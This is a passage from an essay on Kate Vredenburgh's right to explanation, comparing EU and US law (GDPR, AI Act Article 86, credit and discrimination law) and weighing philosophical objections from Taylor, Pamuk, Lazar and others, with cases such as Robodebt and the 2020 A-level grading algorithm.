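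This partly achieves the rethinking of intellectual property that Vredenburgh wants. A judge could still see the rule and decide that CK may not see it, whereas on Vredenburgh's account CK would be owed at least a high-level version. In practice, the law and her account may rarely conflict. Górski says that courts have tended to allow disclosure of the types of data and the main factors, while protecting source code and exact parameters. The hard cases would be those where even the high-level rule is commercially valuable.

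It is less clear that Vredenburgh's right would cover a €10 phone contract, because the stakes seem low. They would be higher if the other operators bought the same score and CK would have had trouble getting any phone contract.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The AI legislation that the EU adopted in July 2026 did not include this amendment.

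### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act contains an explicit right to explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

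Annex III covers many of the institutions Vredenburgh has in mind. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, shows that the list includes AI used in hiring and firing, welfare, credit scoring, school admissions, asylum and the courts. Article 86 excludes only the list's entry on critical infrastructure, such as systems that manage road traffic or the water supply. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply when a human makes the final decision.

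The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act still depends on the decision-maker using AI. It would probably not have covered Australia's Robodebt scheme, even though Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to reclaim benefits. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and Robodebt's averaging was a fixed calculation that officials had chosen.

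Article 13 of the Act also requires transparency, but for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. Suppliers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. A bank that buys a scoring system would receive instructions under Article 13, while Article 86 concerns what the bank tells its applicants. The bank could use the instructions to prepare its explanations for applicants, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* suggests. It couldn't just forward the instructions and expect applicants to understand them.

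Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski argues that it therefore does not cover credit scoring, since Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to an explanation. Borrowers have that right whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a human makes the decision.

Górski wants courts to read such rights as requiring a justification. A judge can't justify a ruling merely by saying that an expert witness had decided the matter, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise have to give more than the score as its reason. This reading would bring the directive close to Vredenburgh's normative explanation, but the directive's text also allows much thinner explanations.

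### Does Article 86 already apply?

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which contain most of the rules on high-risk systems. For systems in Annex III, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and none of the exceptions in the amended Article 113 covers it. Under the literal wording of Article 113, it has therefore applied since the general start date of 2 August 2026.

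However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed. One could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, so people can already tell which systems it means.

The amended Article 111(2) is a greater obstacle to explanations. For high-risk systems on the market before Chapter III takes effect, the Act applies to operators, including the organisations that use the systems, only if the systems' design changes significantly after that date. Every system now in use was on the market before December 2027, so on a literal reading nobody has to provide an Article 86 explanation yet. A bank that keeps its current system unchanged might not have to later either. Public authorities would have until 2 August 2030 to make systems intended for their use comply.

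A court could read Article 111(2) more narrowly, as a grace period for technical requirements that doesn't affect people's remedies. The question is unsettled, and a person who asks for an explanation today can't rely on Article 86. Even an organisation that wanted to comply might struggle, because its supplier's duties under Article 13 have also been postponed.

### What the law still leaves out

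Vredenburgh has not compared these laws with her account point by point. She does describe US discrimination law as requiring a normative explanation once there is evidence of unfairness. The rest of this comparison is inference from her account:

| Law | The rule | Reasons for the rule | General causal advice | Free expert help | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the 2025 judgment | Yes, the procedure and principles applied | Not clearly | No | No, but the data protection authority can step in | Human intervention and a right to contest, in contract and consent cases |
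| AI Act, Article 86 | Partly, as "main elements" of the decision | Not expressly | No | No | Complaint to a regulator about breaches of the Act |
| US credit law | No, only the main factors | No | No | No | No appeal against the refusal, but a right to sue over violations |
| US discrimination law | Once a suspicious pattern appears | Once a suspicious pattern appears | No | Partly, through EEOC investigations | EEOC charge or court |

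None of these laws requires general causal advice. A lender could comply with all of them without telling a rejected borrower what usually helps people repay their loans. Vredenburgh says producing such advice means doing social science, and legislators have so far only asked organisations to describe their own decisions.

Public agencies are the closest equivalent to the free experts in her account. Austria's data protection authority took up CK's case, and the EEOC took up Kyle Behm's. But both acted after a rejection, and a person who wants help preparing an application needs a different service. The regulators meant to receive complaints under the AI Act also aren't all in place yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, published after the July amendments, reports that several member states had yet to appoint authorities to supervise certain AI systems.

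The two EU provisions also do not cover decisions that people make without automated help. A teacher in Europe who lost a job solely because of human observers' ratings could not use either provision to ask for an explanation, though Vredenburgh's right would cover the case.

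## Whether a right to explanation is the right remedy

These gaps in the law matter only if Vredenburgh is right that institutions owe people explanations. Several philosophers think that institutions usually don't, or that they owe explanations to someone else. *The Right to Explanation* answers some of these arguments, but one has to work out how she could answer the others.

### Could people do without explanations?

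Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, consider three versions of the right. The first covers specific bureaucratic decisions. The second rests on public reason, the idea that states must justify their power with reasons citizens can accept. The third would require institutions to explain a whole system of automated decision-making. Karlan and Kugelberg argue that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

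Vredenburgh claims only that explanations protect people better than the alternatives do, so she could accept that some alternative usually works too. It would be more damaging if, say, regular audits turned out to protect people better than explanations in most of the institutions she has in mind. Whether they do is largely an empirical question, and she supports her side with a few cases, such as Kyle Behm's, rather than a systematic comparison.

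Karlan and Kugelberg also object that advocates of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in social and natural science policy. This objection mostly does not apply to Vredenburgh. She demands the same from human officials, and her main example of a normative explanation is a regulator's reasons for changing its internet policy.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can give the kind of explanation people want. Suppose a bank tells a woman that it refused her a mortgage because she has no long-term loan history. She may still wonder why that matters. Loan history could indicate how responsibly people use credit, or it could merely correlate with wealth, which would be a less fair basis for lending. To find out, she needs the reason behind the criterion, but Taylor thinks it may not even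 make sense to ask software for its reasons, and compares this to asking a cloud to explain why it rained on someone.

Taylor also argues that with complex systems, it may be impossible to identify even the factors that made a difference, and that a right to explanation would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a lending system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act, however the system works.

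But Vredenburgh would put the question to the bank, which chose to lend on the basis of this model and can say what it thinks loan history indicates. Taylor anticipates something like this and allows that a system may have an institution's reasons "by proxy", but adds that institutions often keep those reasons opaque too. That seems to be an argument for making institutions disclose them. Taylor also thinks a reason explanation gives the agent's own motivations, which Vredenburgh mostly leaves out.

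Taylor's argument is stronger when nobody chose the criterion. A bank might feed hundreds of variables into a model that gives weight to loan history because it predicted repayment in the past. The bank can honestly say only that this factor predicts repayment. The applicant can object that this is a poor reason, but she still won't know whether loan history reflects responsibility or wealth. The bank would have to investigate to find out, and Vredenburgh does not say how much investigation she would require.

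Vredenburgh responds to the objection about burden by pointing to existing legal duties, though she doesn't deny that her view would require a lot of change.

Examining outcomes can reveal problems that explanations miss, such as bias from skewed arrest data, but it is less useful to the people affected. If an audit finds that a bank refuses 30 percent of applicants from one district and 10 percent from another, a regulator knows where to look, but a rejected applicant still doesn't know whether the bank made a mistake about her or what to do before she applies again. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect autonomy. Vredenburgh can use both outcomes and explanations, since on her account a suspicious pattern of outcomes can trigger a duty to explain.

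### Does explaining make decisions worse?

The objection from accuracy is harder for Vredenburgh to answer because it starts from self-advocacy, the interest she herself appeals to. Cordasco and Véliz (2026), in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that explanations only help self-advocacy if they are reliable (they track the truth) and verifiable (someone else can check them). They argue that in settings where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go, providing such explanations makes decisions less accurate. They think this is true of people and similarly of AI. On their view, requiring "thick" explanations would make decisions systematically worse, so self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to them.

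Suppose a theatre is choosing an artistic director. The panel can't list beforehand everything that would make someone good at the job, and it partly works out what it is looking for by comparing the candidates. If every rejected candidate could demand reasons that an outsider can check, the panel would be tempted to rely on checkable facts, such as years of experience or past ticket sales, and might well choose a worse director.

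This is not much of a worry for a welfare office that applies an income limit, because the law already sets the criterion. Elsewhere, a lot depends on how detailed the explanations have to be. Vredenburgh lets institutions explain a complex way of deciding through simpler rules, and doesn't ask for a checkable account of how an institution like the theatre weighed everything about each candidate. In a footnote, she adds that where officials have a lot of discretion, people may learn little from the rules about who gets what, and can then make do with causal explanations of how such outcomes generally come about. The theatre could describe what usually helps people get such posts, without having to score anyone.

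This reply has limits, because Vredenburgh also says that false explanations are useless or harmful. A panel that discovers its criteria along the way can truthfully announce only something vague, like "we want good artistic judgement", which is of little use to candidates. Cordasco and Véliz seem right that self-advocacy doesn't support detailed explanations everywhere. Vredenburgh can probably concede this, since she already accepts rougher explanations when institutions distribute benefits such as jobs.

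Cordasco and Véliz think that people sometimes have a claim to thick explanations, but on grounds of legality, fairness or trust. Their view may still be close to Vredenburgh's, since she thinks self-advocacy matters so much because hierarchical institutions can't be fair or legitimate without it.

The disagreement is sharpest over punishments and entitlements, where Vredenburgh would rule out some opaque procedures even if they were more accurate. She doesn't defend this loss of accuracy at length, but one can reconstruct a defence from what she says about punishment. A court that punishes people for breaking rules they had no way of knowing treats them illegitimately, however often it convicts the right person.

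People who put accuracy first often appeal to medicine, where most patients would rather have a treatment that works than one their doctor can explain. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, replies that medicine is unusual. Researchers can test treatments in trials, patients in a good health system have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. These conditions are often missing when institutions use software to exercise power over people.

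Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, questions whether accurate software leads to accurate decisions, since a person usually has the final say. In one experiment Buijsman cites, participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 percent of the time without help and 53.9 percent with advice from a system that was 86 percent accurate, because they stuck to their own answer in 72 percent of disagreements. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those who had a system with 85 percent accuracy did worse and put in less effort than those whose system had 75 percent accuracy.

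One could take the first of these results as a reason to remove the human, since anyone who had always followed the software would have got 86 percent of the reviews right. Buijsman admits that if an opaque system still produces better results overall, there is no outcome-based argument against it. Standard technical explanations have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments, although explanations designed for a specific task have helped in a few studies. Buijsman's case for explanations therefore depends a good deal on other values, including Vredenburgh's self-advocacy.

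Buijsman proposes keeping opaque AI away from the final decision. One system for suspected sepsis suggests hypotheses and further tests, and doctors then make a diagnosis they can explain with the test results. At one health insurer, software pays out the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without help from AI. Anyone whose claim is rejected can then get an explanation from the employee who rejected it.

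This fits Vredenburgh's view quite well, provided the employee has a rule and can say what justifies it. It works less well when people are competing for the same thing. If a university's software filled 80 of 100 places and staff filled the other 20, a rejected applicant could find out how she compared with others for those 20 places, but not why the software had given the other 80 to other applicants.

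### The person affected or the public

Vredenburgh's right to explanation belongs to the person subject to the decision. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency* (2025), argues that some explanations given to individuals make them more dependent on the state. Her example is child protection, where authorities already use software to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. If the software also told parents what they would have to change to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house, they could act on the advice but couldn't judge whether it made sense. With so much at stake, they would have little choice but to follow it, and the state would gain power over how they live.

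Technical transparency creates a different kind of dependence, because most people need an expert to interpret the information. Pamuk points out that these experts often work for the company that designed the system.

She proposes that officials give the public a system-level justification. They would have to defend what they set the system up to optimise, how the developers trained it and how well that worked, and how it distributes benefits and burdens across society. Pamuk applies this to "Catch and Revoke", a US policy announced in March 2025, under which the State Department uses AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. A student could learn from a counterfactual explanation which phrases led officials to revoke her visa, and other students would learn to avoid them. A system-level justification would cover how officials defined support for terrorism,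 whose posts they trained the system on, and how they weighed wrongly revoking a visa against missing a real sympathiser.

Pamuk says she departs from Vredenburgh because Vredenburgh's right applies to individuals rather than to the system. But their demands overlap more than this suggests. A rule-based normative explanation is general too, because the rule and the reasons for it are the same for every applicant. Both philosophers also discuss notice-and-comment procedures, like the one on net neutrality. Pamuk's justifications go further, though, because Vredenburgh's definition doesn't require an agency to defend its error rates or the effects on different groups.

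Lazar also thinks that institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community. He imagines a town that uses a computer to appoint 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the selection. When a constable orders somebody to pick up litter, neither that person nor any bystander can tell whether the constable has the authority, and Lazar argues that the town has therefore failed to confer any. More generally, he thinks citizens can authorise power only if they can check that officials use it legitimately. Officials must be able to explain their decisions when the community asks, but they don't have to explain every one.

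Lazar describes Vredenburgh's argument as "orthogonal (and complementary)" to his own, and he too wants institutions to say which rules their systems apply. But the two accounts can lead to different results. A tax authority might explain to a parliamentary committee how it selects returns for audit, which could satisfy Lazar without helping anyone evade tax. Vredenburgh's account would presumably give taxpayers themselves a claim to at least a high-level version of the rule.

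The UK's A-level results in 2020 are a useful test for all three views. With exams cancelled because of the pandemic, the government used an algorithm to predict students' grades, partly from earlier results at their schools. Almost 40 percent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools fared worst. According to Pamuk, the algorithm met Lazar's procedural standards, since it was properly authorised, followed rules and did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. The public turned against it because the government's account of its choices, including its aim of limiting grade inflation, let people see how those choices had favoured private schools. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned.

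Pamuk thinks that telling students individually how to get a better grade would have hidden the problem. That may be true of such counterfactual explanations, but Vredenburgh asks for an explanation of the rule itself. A student would have learned that her grade depended partly on how other students had done at her school in earlier years. She could do nothing about that, so the competition would fail Vredenburgh's requirement that everyone be able to conform to the rules about equally well. Vredenburgh does not discuss this case, but her individual right could have exposed much the same unfairness.

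Pamuk's worry about experts is more troubling for Vredenburgh, who relies on experts, provided free of charge, to make explanations usable. She compares them to caseworkers and union representatives. A union representative works for the employees, but a caseworker works for the welfare office and may be reluctant to encourage an appeal against it. Vredenburgh wants the experts to act as advocates too, but doesn't say how they would stay independent of the institutions that might have to pay them.

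An individual right applies more clearly to private companies. Pamuk writes about governments, which, unlike banks, act in their citizens' name. Lazar applies his full standards to companies that govern on the public's behalf, such as platforms that enforce copyright law, but he allows that standards of procedural legitimacy may not apply to ordinary market power. A borrower who wants to know why a bank turned her down would get more from Vredenburgh's right.

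### Small decisions that add up

Vredenburgh limits the right to high-stakes decisions. Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024), in *Algorithmic decision-making*, think this kind of test is too simple, because a low-stakes decision can be part of a high-stakes pattern. They argue that such a decision may also give someone a right to an explanation.

For example, a delivery platform might deduct £2 from a courier's pay whenever its software classifies a delivery as late. A single deduction hardly calls for an explanation. But ten a week would cost the courier £1,040 a year, and it would be odd to dismiss each one as too small to matter.

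Vredenburgh gives part of an answer, since she also asks how much depends on a given set of criteria in a society. The rest of the reply is a reconstruction. Because her explanations state rules, the platform could account for a whole year of deductions by explaining once what counts as late and why. It would therefore make sense to assess the stakes of the rule rather than of each deduction.

Munch and colleagues are right that stakes are harder to apply than they look, and the difficulty is greater when several institutions create the pattern. Each employer that rejected Kyle Behm over the same personality test could have said that losing one hourly job was not a serious setback. An employer may also not know which tests the others use, so it can't tell whether it owes an applicant an explanation. The company that sells the test knows how many employers use it and could bear some of the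 duty to explain. That would fit Vredenburgh's reasons for the right, but she assigns the duty to decision-makers and doesn't discuss their suppliers.

### Appeals, indifference and scarcity

Vredenburgh describes the right to explanation as one part of a package of rights that support each other, and she doesn't claim that explanations are enough on their own. An explanation achieves little without an appeals process, which in turn does little for people who don't know whether they should appeal. She says the burden of requiring explanations may be intolerable where the other protections are weak.

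Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, would add access to evidence to the package. A borrower who learns that her credit history is too short still can't check the lender's data or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. In the cases that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence won 101 of 109, while people without any won 1 of 11. Stewart says the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, so it doesn't prove that access made the difference. Six cases against online platforms failed despite full access, because US law shields platforms from liability. These cases illustrate Vredenburgh's point that information is of little use without a remedy.

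Stewart proposes letting people change the inputs to a system to see whether the result changes. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, except that the borrower chooses which inputs to change. It would reduce the dependence that worries Pamuk, but the borrower would still need Vredenburgh's normative explanation to learn why an input matters.

Some problems with automated decisions would remain even if institutions explained every decision. Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, argues that AI in public administration often resembles a street-level bureaucrat, an official who applies policy to individual members of the public, more than a neutral tool or a policymaker. She thinks these systems often act as indifferent bureaucrats, which can make the moral dispositions within an agency too uniform. In an office with 20 caseworkers, a claimant with disorganized paperwork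 has some chance of getting one who will take extra trouble to help her. If a single system handles every claim, she gets the same treatment each time she applies, and a clear explanation of the agency's rule would leave her no better off.

Vredenburgh's other limit concerns institutions that make self-advocacy too important. When there are few ways to reach a good position in life, people badly need advice on how to qualify, and institutions may seem to owe each of them highly personalised help at enormous cost. She thinks the best response is sometimes to deal with the scarcity itself, so that less depends on how well people can navigate the rules. Here she agrees with Karlan and Kugelberg that an explanation isn't always the best means. The same reasoning could apply to the design of benefits. A state that pays child benefit to every parent has much less to explain than one that sets an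 income limit, checks incomes every year and demands overpayments back.
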